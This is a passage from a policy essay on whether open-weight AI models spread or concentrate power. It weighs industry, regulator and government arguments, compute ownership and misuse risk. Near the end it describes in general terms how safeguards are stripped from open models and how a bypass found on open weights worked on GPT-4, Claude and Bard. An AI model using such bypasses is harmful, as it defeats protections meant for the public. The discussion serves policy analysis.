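Asawa and Gonzalez propose independent public-interest institutions as a middle ground between secrecy and unrestricted release. Trusted researchers could securely examine a model's inner workings under rules the laboratories do not control. They point to medicine, where companies develop drugs but regulators and outside scientists help judge them. They also note that independent scientists understood enough about nuclear weapons to warn the public and challenge government policy, even though the designs stayed secret.

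Informed critics of that kind would be valuable, but citizens would have to rely on experts to speak for them, and on governments and companies to keep paying the experts. Asawa and Gonzalez note that some of today's frontier laboratories began with similar public aims and changed when they needed more money. They propose permanent funding from government, industry and philanthropy, which would be hard to secure. Neither their institutions nor Konwinski's commons would necessarily give the newspaper a model to download.

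### Which premises the authors defend

The table shows how each author treats the five premises. "Assumes" means the argument needs the premise but the author gives little or no support for it, and "silent" means the argument does not depend on the premise.

| | Permanence | Closeness | Supply | Independence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Argues | Assumes | Argues briefly | Assumes | Argues |
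| Joint statement | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Argues, as regards safety |
| Buterin | Assumes | Doubts | Says it needs new funding | Assumes | Argues, if defences come too |
| Krikorian | Assumes | Argues, for everyday tasks | Assumes | Argues | Assumes |
| Konwinski | Silent | Doubts | Says it needs a commons | Silent | Argues, for researchers |
| Asawa and Gonzalez | Accepts, as a danger | Doubts | Doubts | Silent | Doubts |

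Howard's entry for closeness needs a caveat because, although he wanted everyone to have "the full power of AI", he acknowledged that the best open models of July 2023 were not as good as GPT-4 or Claude. He expected open models to improve quickly and mentioned growing investment from donors, governments and companies, which is also most of his case for supply.

Independence gets the least attention. Krikorian argues for it mainly by describing what goes wrong when a company runs the model and profits from its answers. He also wants models that people can inspect and tune to their own values, but doing so would not remove a bias nobody had noticed.

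## The competition and sovereignty case made by companies and governments

Howard and Buterin feared that a small group could use AI to rule everyone else. Companies and governments that support open weights mostly worry instead about depending on a supplier they can't replace. When they write about power, they usually mean a company's power over its customers or one country's power over another.

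### Zuckerberg's letter of 2024

Mark Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, when Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1. He told developers that they could fine-tune Llama on their own data, keep confidential material from model vendors, and run the largest version for about half the cost of a closed model such as GPT-4o. They would also avoid relying on a vendor that could change the model or its terms. He said that he had learned the risk of such reliance from Apple's rules for the iPhone, and that Meta could afford to give models away because its business didn't depend on selling access to them.

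He also made the political argument that open models would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. But he saw the greater compute of governments and other large institutions as a safeguard against criminals misusing Llama. He argued that if everyone has models of about the same generation, these institutions can use their extra compute to keep misusers in check.

Zuckerberg therefore counted the state's greater computing power as a safeguard, whereas the newspaper considers it the problem. His reasoning holds when the threat is a fraudster, provided that the institution with more computing power behaves well.

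He also thought China would get closed models anyway, because spies could steal a file that fits on a thumb drive. He expected closure to leave the best models with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without. He wanted American companies to work closely with the US government and its allies so that those governments could stay ahead, but a government's head start puts anyone investigating it at a disadvantage.

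### The letter of July 2026

The Chinese developer Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that it ranked among the world's most capable models. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distilling an American model.

ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report of 20 July, describes US officials already looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The options included procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut Americans off from their technology unless the government granted a licence.

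*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, IBM, the investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and developers of open models such as Meta and Mistral. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, also signed, as did the non-profits Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, although both mostly offer closed models. By 2 August the list had grown to 235 companies, by Willison's count. Anthropic did not sign and published its own position, which stressed the risk of misuse.

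Axios observed that a company's position on open weights tends to depend on how it makes money. Signatories could also want some restrictions. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were both privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models.

Microsoft and the other signatories argued first that open weights create competition. A startup can build a product on an open model without training its own, and several companies can sell access to the same model, so they have to compete on price and service. The argument is good for everyday applications but weaker at the frontier, because an open model doesn't push down the price of a stronger model for jobs that only the stronger model can do. The signatories expected customers to keep using the largest models for "genuine frontier problems".

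They also argued that open weights give customers control. A company that fine-tunes a closed model on its vendor's servers usually cannot take the result to another vendor, but if it fine-tunes an open-weight model, it keeps the adapted file. The newspaper would benefit in the same way, although the letter is mainly about organisations that want to build expertise and keep the profits from it.

Finally, they argued that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". Such models can suffer breaches or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Open weights help when one host goes offline, but less when the fault is in the weights themselves, because every copy has it. NTIA's *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, a chapter of its 2024 report, warns that a popular open model could create its own "algorithmic monoculture", in which many products rely on one model and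 share its failures.

Microsoft and the others treated the permanence premise as a risk, acknowledging that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answered that people defending computer systems need models comparable to the attackers'. They asked the government to expand access to compute for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, avoid "premature restrictions", and not treat all distillation as theft.

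The letter repeatedly appeals to sovereignty, but it attributes that sovereignty in one passage to the institutions that engineers and entrepreneurs built on open-source software and in another to the United States. China's president, Xi Jinping, had made a similar appeal a week earlier at a conference in Shanghai. Lichtenberg reports that Xi presented China as the champion of openness, offered AI training to developing countries and urged the world to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". A government that censors its own citizens can thus promote open models as a way for other countries to escape American control. Sovereignty in this sense protects a country from foreign suppliers but does not protect its people from their own government.

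### Competition authorities and the market for models

Among officials, competition enforcers came closest to making a pure case against concentration. In July 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a statement on open-weight models. Jung's *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting* quotes the benefits they listed, including more competition, more consumer choice and lower costs. The staff also noted that some open-weight models run on a consumer's own device, which improves privacy.

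Lina Khan, the commission's chair at the time, explained the reasoning to startup founders on 25 July (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024). Training a model takes rare engineers, expensive compute and a lot of data, so companies that control these inputs can shut out smaller ones. Open weights let a startup spend its money on a product instead of on training a model. They also free it from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", who might suddenly raise the price of access.

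Khan attached conditions to her support:

- **Ownership.** A company may be open at first to attract developers, then close its product once they depend on it. She cited the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, which had let outside developers build on Facebook and later cut off those that challenged it.
- **Licences.** A developer can publish weights under terms that prevent anyone from using them to compete with it.
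- **Misuse.** Criminals were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of people without their consent.

She called openness "just one way" to help startups compete. The FTC was also investigating partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, because open weights would be of little help to a startup that couldn't buy computing power at a fair price.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had reached a similar view in its *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* of September 2023. One of its proposed principles was a lasting diversity of business models, both open and closed, without favouring open models. In its April 2024 update, the CMA counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few technology companies to AI developers, and worried that these deals could weaken competition.

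Vestager, Cardell and colleagues' *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024), published on the same day as Zuckerberg's letter, raises the concern that a few companies could control the chips, data and expertise that everyone else needs. The chief British and European competition officials signed it, as did Khan and the US Justice Department's head of antitrust.

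These authorities had an economic aim, and Khan spoke of American growth, but in their documents they treated industrial policy as secondary and hardly cited rivalry with China as a reason. Their argument is limited because they define concentration as market power, which leaves out what a government can order competing suppliers to do.

### NTIA's caution

The US government's most careful assessment is the NTIA report of 30 July 2024, which President Biden had requested in an executive order the previous October.

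NTIA began with the economics of information goods. An AI model, like a television programme, costs a great deal to make once and little to copy, whereas a car maker has to pay for steel and labour for every car. The company with the most customers can spread the initial cost most widely and spend more on improving its product, which brings it more customers. Such markets tend towards a few dominant companies. To illustrate the gap between public and private spending, NTIA compared a federal research programme that had requested $2.6 billion over six years with Meta, which was expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024.

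NTIA thought open weights probably wouldn't break this pattern at the frontier, where companies still need compute and skilled staff to train leading models. It expected the benefit further downstream. Even if only a few companies train models, thousands can use them to build legal research tools or customer service systems, and a niche community can adapt one to its needs when no large company would make a model for it.

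NTIA also warned that open weights could make a market look more competitive than it is. If a hundred products run on the same two models and three clouds, the number of brands is a poor guide to who controls the market. A large company might release weights to make its technology the standard, let outsiders improve it for free and collect licence fees later. NTIA was unsure how much any of this would affect market concentration and called for further study.

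NTIA and Khan support this case less strongly than defenders of open weights sometimes suggest. NTIA accepted the concern about monopoly but thought open weights would increase competition mainly among companies that build on models. Khan's remarks were more optimistic, although her conditions overlap with much of NTIA's reservation.

NTIA (2024) presented its report as "embracing openness" while calling for active monitoring of risks. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence about the most capable models, compare it with thresholds for concern, and consider limiting access if a model crossed them. A newspaper counting on future open-weight releases would depend on a permission the government had explicitly kept the option to withdraw.

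### The EU's conditional exemption

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence from its rules on AI systems, unless they are high-risk, have a prohibited use or fall under the transparency rules that cover chatbots and deepfakes, among other things. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights, architecture and usage information also doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

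The second exemption does not apply when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. Meta's technical paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training the largest Llama 3.1 model used 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. The exemption therefore helps developers of modest models more than developers whose models come closest to those that institutions have.

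The Llama 3.1 licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission to use the model. Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a model does not qualify for the exemption if its licence bans commercial use or sets limits based on the number of users. This partly addresses Khan's concern about licences that hold back competitors.

The Act's preamble gives industrial reasons for favouring open source, namely that it contributes to research, innovation and growth in the Union's economy. Building on free weights may make a European startup less dependent on American companies, but legislators did not make the exemption conditional on any effect on market power.

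### The American plan of 2025

The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, goes further in promoting open models. Its one anti-concentration reason is that startups can use open models without depending on a closed provider. The next reason is that businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to an outside vendor. This is the newspaper's argument for keeping its documents in-house, but the plan is also meant to benefit the ministry.

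The plan's main aim was geopolitical. The administration wanted leading open models "founded on American values", and thought they had "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards in business and research. It proposed a better market for compute, so that startups and academics could buy it without long contracts, and told NTIA to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. It left developers to decide whether to release their weights.

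This reasoning doesn't require weights to be free everywhere. If the purpose is to make American models the standard, a successful Chinese open model is a setback, no matter how much it reduces the market power of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Washington in late 2026

American policy in 2026 followed that logic, with support for open models at home and growing pressure on Chinese ones. Three unnamed people told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) that the White House's voluntary review framework would check the cybersecurity risks of top products from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempt open models (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The White House had not published the framework at the time.

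The exemption is not clearly an endorsement of open models. It spares their developers a review, but Dahlkamp and colleagues also note that these models did not yet match the best American ones, so officials may have considered them less urgent. That reason soon weakened. In September an American frontier developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to a joint report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026). The developer competes with Zhipu, but a US government standards institute also called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

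Congress was considering more direct support through the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Representative Gabe Evans introduced and a House subcommittee passed on 1 September. The bill would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to the adoption of American open models and help remove them (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The department would also examine models from "foreign adversaries" for data risks, censorship and weak safeguards, and publish comparisons with American ones. Only a model from a US person could count as a "qualified open model", so an equally free model from Moonshot would not qualify and the department would examine it for risks instead.

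The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House preferred banning specific Chinese models to a general ban. On 24 July, the day of the industry letter, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside tools based on them. It made the order public only in October. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* lists the department's reasons, including DeepSeek's storage of data in China and flaws in its iPhone app.

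Those two reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, not weights run offline. The department also gave a broader reason, that "the models themselves may contain malware", according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. But a ban on both the app and every tool built on the weights makes no allowance for the control that open weights are supposed to give agencies.

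In November, Trump administration officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, three people told Reuters (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by Hindustan Times). One likely target was Airbnb, which uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba for customer service. Airbnb replied that it runs its few Chinese models only through American service providers, which keeps its data separate. Disclosure would not stop Airbnb from using these models, but it might embarrass the company into switching.

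The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China published their joint report two days later, after a seven-month investigation. Their Republican chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Rural carriers had bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen thought models would be harder to remove, since people can download them, rename them and build them into other products. They also accused Chinese developers of attracting users with subsidised models and then tightening the licences. Khan had described the same strategy two years earlier, using American examples.

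The chairmen wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes the American replacement they proposed, a "national American open-weight initiative" that would offer public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. That access would give American developers a legal way to learn from closed models, which the chairmen accuse Chinese companies of doing by fraud. If the initiative worked, the newspaper would have better American models to choose from, and a government programme would be one of its suppliers.

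### Citizens and their own government

None of these documents contains the argument that citizens should hold capable models as a check on their own government. The FTC staff came close when they praised the privacy of models that run on a consumer's device, since officials cannot then get the data from a cloud company. The letter's phrase "single points of failure" could also support the argument, since a government has only a few companies to pressure when there are only a few closed models. But the signatories wrote about breaches, misuse and technical faults. They did not mention that the government had ordered Anthropic the month before to suspend two of its models, though Willison thought the order made their worry about restrictions reasonable.

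The AI Act's bans protect Europeans from public authorities by restricting what anyone may do with AI, whoever holds the weights. They prohibit social scoring and most police use of live facial recognition in public places, and they apply to open-source systems as well. They do not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

American officials take seriously the risk that a state could influence people through a model. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China warned that a company using a model also brings in the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of those who trained it. That is a good argument for independence, but the committees applied it to China. The Action Plan similarly called for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions. It also told federal agencies to buy language models only from developers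 that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". The government would decide what counts as bias, which gives developers who want federal contracts a reason to please it. The US government has much less control over American developers than the Chinese government has over Chinese ones, but an American newspaper would still need to ask what obligations its model's developer had to the government.

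The omission is weak evidence of what these companies and officials believe. Companies trying to persuade the White House are unlikely to argue that citizens need protection from it, and officials seldom describe themselves as a threat. Some signatories, including Mozilla, have made broader arguments about power elsewhere. Still, these documents offer official support for the claims about monopoly, with NTIA's reservations, and national advantage, but not for the claims about matching institutions or resisting capture.

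A newspaper can use a freely published model regardless of why the government allowed it, but the reason matters when the government's interests change. Officials who support open models to help their own industry can restrict foreign ones without contradicting themselves, even if the foreign ones are the best a citizen can get. The American measures in force in 2026 applied mainly to government agencies, and the DeepSeek order did not stop a newspaper from downloading DeepSeek's weights. An Entity List decision of the kind the Commerce Department had considered could have prevented that download.

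## The objection that power stays with whoever owns the computing

Even if no government restricts open weights, a ministry can run the same model as a newspaper on far more machines. Some critics think this difference in computing power matters more than who has a copy of the model.

### Orwell's rule

George Orwell made a similar argument about weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945. He complained that newspapers had hardly asked how difficult the bomb was to make. As a general rule, he argued, an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic ones.

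The musket worked fairly well, and almost any country could make it. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could make it. It was also cheap and easy to smuggle, and it used little ammunition. Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could therefore fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Only three or four countries could make an atomic bomb, so Orwell expected it to leave power in even fewer hands.

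He added, however, that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Rifles stayed cheap in the twentieth century, but rebels with rifles had much less chance against an army with tanks and bombers. He also thought a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might instead have brought back barbarism.

Orwell allowed for exceptions to his rule. Britain and the United States are obvious ones, since both owned battleships and bombers in 1945 and still held elections. His rule is about what people can do when elections and courts no longer restrain the state, which is the situation defenders of open weights fear most.

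### Rifles, factories and ammunition

A downloaded model looks like a rifle, since it costs almost nothing to copy and is easier to smuggle than any gun, while a frontier data centre looks more like an atomic bomb. *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (Stanley, 2025), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), applies Orwell's rule to language models. Stanley thought of them as tanks when ChatGPT appeared in 2022. By August 2025 he hoped they might turn out more like muskets, because more companies could build them and useful ones ran on personal computers.

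His hope depended partly on training becoming cheaper relative to what people need. Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, argued that making models bigger had begun to bring much smaller gains. Spending has not slowed, however. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025. It also reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In May 2026, Epoch AI still described models' capabilities as growing rapidly.

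*All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts AI with the computers of the 1970s, which were becoming smaller and more widely distributed. AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and the essay asks who rules that country.

Some researchers doubt that size will keep deciding who holds power. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls this assumption the "Big Compute" paradigm and argues that small models and decentralised methods are undermining it. Orwell's examples also support the case for downloadable models more than they first appear to. A Tibetan fighter could use a rifle without owning a rifle factory, and the newspaper can likewise use a copy of a model without owning a data centre. But buyers who were refused rifles by one country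 could try scores of others that made them, whereas only a few organisations can train a model near the frontier.

Running an open-weight model takes computing power, and developers increasingly get better answers by letting a model compute for longer before it replies. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites an estimate that ten times as much inference can improve results as much as three to ten times as much training compute. If a ministry and a newspaper had identical weights, but the ministry used a hundred times as much inference on each question, its copy would perform like a model with nine to a hundred times the training compute, assuming the estimate held for both tenfold increases. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases, so the ministry couldn't extend its lead indefinitely this way.

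Ord concludes that heavier use of inference would make open weights somewhat less important, with both good and bad effects. *The Politics of Inference Scaling* describes a period when a president and an ordinary citizen used the same language models, and the citizen could get the best help available for no more than $20. Prices now range far higher, so the best help may go to whoever can pay for it.

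Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to a related essay by Ord, objects that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. This helps the newspaper with clerical work, because the same contracts become cheaper to sort. It helps less in a contest with the ministry, because the ministry's costs fall too and it can spend the savings on more inference.

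The newspaper can still concentrate its computing on a few questions. Ord says that extra inference helps most with long, methodical problems and problems whose answers people can check, and that a user can use a thousand times more of it on a hard question than on an easy one. The reporters could run the workstation for a week on their most important question, such as which losing bids came from companies that the winner secretly owned. Ord makes this point about people seeking information on chemical or biological weapons, who also need high performance on only a few tasks.

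### What the large companies keep

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have made the fullest case that open models do not change who holds power, first in a 2023 working paper, *Open (For Business)*, and then in a 2024 *Nature* article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed*. They argue that a few large companies keep control of the compute, data, skilled labour, development frameworks and means of distribution even when someone publishes a model. The technology commentator Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes their complaint that people project the promises of open-source software onto AI despite the difference in cost.

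Compute is the clearest case. Widder and his co-authors call it a significant barrier to reusing "even the most maximally 'open' AI systems", in a passage of the working paper that NTIA quotes. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates releasing a model from making it accessible, because many researchers lack the resources to use a large one. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI compute it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use.

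A company that runs a closed model also has a less obvious advantage in data. It can see what people ask and which answers they reject, and use these records to improve the next version. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, point out that when many organisations run their own copies of an open model, such records stay scattered among them. The newspaper makes this worse by working offline, which keeps the source's letters private but also prevents anyone outside from learning from its reporters' corrections.

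Skilled staff turn weights into a product by adding search, access to other software and regular updates. Tan and colleagues note that companies often keep this work private even when they publish the model. The two best-known programming frameworks for building and running models came from Google (TensorFlow) and Facebook (PyTorch). NTIA cites the policy researcher Alex Engler, who suggested in 2021 that giving these frameworks away might have further entrenched both companies.

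Distribution may matter most to ordinary users. Google can put its model into its search engine and Microsoft can put one into Office, so people get AI without choosing it. Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, gives the example of email. Anyone can set up an email server, but most people use Gmail or one of a few other services because that is easier. He quotes Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike: "people don't want to run their own servers".

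Widder and his co-authors go further and argue that openness can extend the owners' reach. NTIA drew partly on their work when it warned that a large company might release weights to set a standard and get free improvements. Microsoft's support for an open model from Meta in July 2023 fits this account. When asked why Microsoft would back a rival to OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily, a spokesperson said that offering developers a choice of models would help extend Microsoft's position as the leading cloud platform for AI. Microsoft could gain from Meta's release because many of the model's users would need to rent computers.

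The ACLU and other groups also warned NTIA that the big cloud companies were not required to host open models. These companies could make it harder or more expensive to use a rival's model than their own.

This is strong evidence that open weights alone won't break up the industry, but it is less relevant to the newspaper. Meta's role in creating PyTorch does not let it read or interrupt the reporters' work on an offline machine, and Microsoft earns nothing when the newspaper runs a model on a workstation it already owns.

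### Four meanings of democratisation

Companies often say that open release "democratises" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found in *Democratising AI* that people use the word for four aims. Democratising use means making AI easier for more people to use. Democratising development means helping more people design and build it. Democratising profits means spreading the money it earns, perhaps through taxes or a binding promise by AI companies to give away windfall profits. Democratising governance means giving the people AI affects a say in decisions about its use, development and profits.

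Downloading a model lets the newspaper use it and, through fine-tuning, take a small part in development. The download doesn't give the reporters a share of anyone's profits or a vote on how the ministry uses AI. Seger and colleagues list model sharing and access to compute as separate ways of democratising development, and a company can share its model without giving anyone access to its compute.

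They rank governance above the other three. Wider access can also do harm, so they think its value depends on whether the people affected want it, and a democratic public might decide to restrict some models as it restricts some medicines. They apply this to Emad Mostaque, who objected to an unelected body controlling AI even though his own company, Stability AI, was also unelected. He did not say who should decide whether to release a model.

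Seger and colleagues' ranking is more convincing as a criticism of companies than as advice to people who distrust their government. They propose hearings, referendums and assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, all of which need officials who will act on the results. They acknowledge that existing democratic institutions can settle these questions only in democratic societies. Where a ruling party controls the hearings, it can call its own restrictions democratic, and a model the newspaper can run without official approval becomes more valuable.

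### Insufficient or useless

Kapoor and colleagues accept much of the objection, saying that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration in computing and specialised hardware. But they also object to closed developers alone deciding what a model may acceptably do, and that power doesn't come from owning chips. The developer of an open-weight model makes the first decision, and anyone who builds on the model can make a different one. For example, the newspaper can have its copy discuss allegations against named officials while a primary school has its copy refuse.

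This reply works best for people who have their own hardware. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers may be able to arrange with specialised hosting companies to monitor or moderate what customers do. Whoever owns the computing can then recover some of the control that developers gave up by releasing the weights.

The objection would make open weights useless only if every benefit required as much compute as an opponent has. The newspaper doesn't need that much for privacy or clerical work. It does need close to that much when it competes directly with the ministry, so the objection most weakens the claim that citizens can match institutions. It also weakens the monopoly claim for chips and frontier training. Open weights still help people who own their machines resist capture, but a government could cut off everyone who rents computing by pressuring a few cloud companies.

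Keeping weights closed would not spread ownership of computing more widely. Microsoft would still own its data centres if Meta had never released a model, and the newspaper would have no alternative to a rented service. Widder and his co-authors show that large companies can profit from openness, but that profit does not necessarily come at users' expense. Their argument is strongest against politicians and executives who offer open weights as a substitute for competition policy or public spending.

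### Public computing

If open weights are not enough, governments could provide some of what is missing. Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" without the means to run them. They compare open models to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue is so large that readers must hire a private guide to find anything. They want public money to pay for inference, further training and maintenance as well as the first training run. They also want publicly accountable institutions, such as universities and national laboratories, to host the models.

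The French government, for example, funded BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. According to Seger and colleagues, more than a thousand volunteers developed it over a year, and Tan and colleagues add that the volunteers trained it on a French public supercomputer. Sweden built GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT handled Nordic languages poorly. The American National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers shared access to open-weight models, but Tan and colleagues describe it as one of very few projects that fund inference.

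Public models might be worse than commercial ones. *Build AI by the People, for the People* argues that wider access would be worth some loss of quality, and doubts that the loss is inevitable. It rejects the cheaper option of having the US government license models from big technology companies, because that would not go far enough. This seems right for the newspaper, since a licence paid for by the government would make it depend on both the government and the company.

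Public ownership of the machines raises a harder problem when citizens need protection from the state. Tan and colleagues include China's close control of private companies among their four models of public AI, alongside Sweden's language model and New York's shared academic computing. Public AI as they define it can therefore strengthen a government that censors its citizens. They take the risk of capture seriously and suggest a multilateral organisation made up of national bodies. They also cite the Global Positioning System (GPS) as a success of public institutions, although the US military deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000.

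Even a well-run public data centre would hold whatever the reporters uploaded to it. They could upload only the ministry's published tenders, fine-tune a model on them there, then download the model and use it to read the leaked letters on their own workstation.

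## The objection that what citizens can download, attackers can too

A criminal who wants to break into the newspaper can download the same model as its reporters. The advantage premise therefore depends partly on how much damage attackers can do with an open-weight model and how well everyone else can use it to protect themselves.

### Amodei's statement

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the industry letter of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Some people accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July.

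Amodei thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones because it is very hard to monitor their use or to apply guardrails, the filters and training that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Developers also can't withdraw weights after releasing them. If a customer of a closed model starts asking how to sabotage a power station, the company can notice, close the account and tighten its guardrails. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this when someone runs a copy at home. Amodei accepts the permanence premise but considers permanence a danger.

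His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving the same model to a million law-abiding people would not protect them, because they would still need factories, clinical trials and nurses. The letter claimed that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, but he thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

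He also conceded that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. He agreed with the letter that they widen access, strengthen competition for some uses and give customers more control.

Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would not hinder terrorists, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Nor would it address his greatest fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them for conquest or to repress its own people. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. He proposed three other measures:

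1. The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling.
2. It should crack down on large-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier.
3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass through safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global, and that China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

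The testing rule treats open and closed models equally, but it could restrict open weights more. If a closed model fails, its developer can restrict access to it, but the developer of an open-weight model may have no remedy except to keep the weights private. Scott Alexander noted this difficulty in August in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that Amodei does not directly say in his statement what should happen then.

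Anthropic sells closed models, so it would profit from such restrictions. Its reported lobbying for limits on Chinese open models is compatible with opposing a general ban, but it is a reason not to rely on Amodei's assurances alone. But OpenAI and Google also depend on selling closed models and signed the letter anyway, so commercial interest doesn't fully explain Anthropic's position.

### When publication helps attackers

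*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already made much of this argument. It accepted that open-source publication had done far more good than harm for most software and AI, and that the models of the time were arguably not capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. But it predicted that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release, at least initially.

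The paper's most useful contribution to the dispute is a set of considerations, taken from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, for judging whether publishing something helps attackers or defenders more:

- whether either side could have obtained the knowledge anyway
- whether they can understand and apply it
- how many more people will work on defences as a result
- whether an effective defence exists
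- how hard it is to get that defence to everyone who needs it

Ordinary software does well on this list. Attackers can often find a flaw without help, and programmers who know about it can usually write and distribute a fix quickly. A new virus does badly, because a vaccine takes a long time to develop and then has to reach millions of people. AI-assisted hacking falls in between. A model that finds a flaw in the newspaper's website can probably also suggest a fix, but a hospital running twenty-year-old equipment may be unable to install one. The letter's claim about defenders is therefore more plausible for hacking than for biology, where Amodei's doubt is more plausible.

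The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch, and attackers have a reason to keep the old one. An open-weight release can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. The 2023 paper describes researchers who used the weights of two open models to develop a way around safety training, then found that it also worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard.

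Removing safeguards is generally easier than giving a model a new dangerous ability. Some safeguards are filters separate from the weights, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Others come from training, and further training can undo them. An attacker needs suitable data and more expertise to teach a model something harmful it doesn't already know. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model, and that standard tests often miss the change. The newspaper might accidentally weaken the safeguards in its own copy by training it on ten years of tenders.

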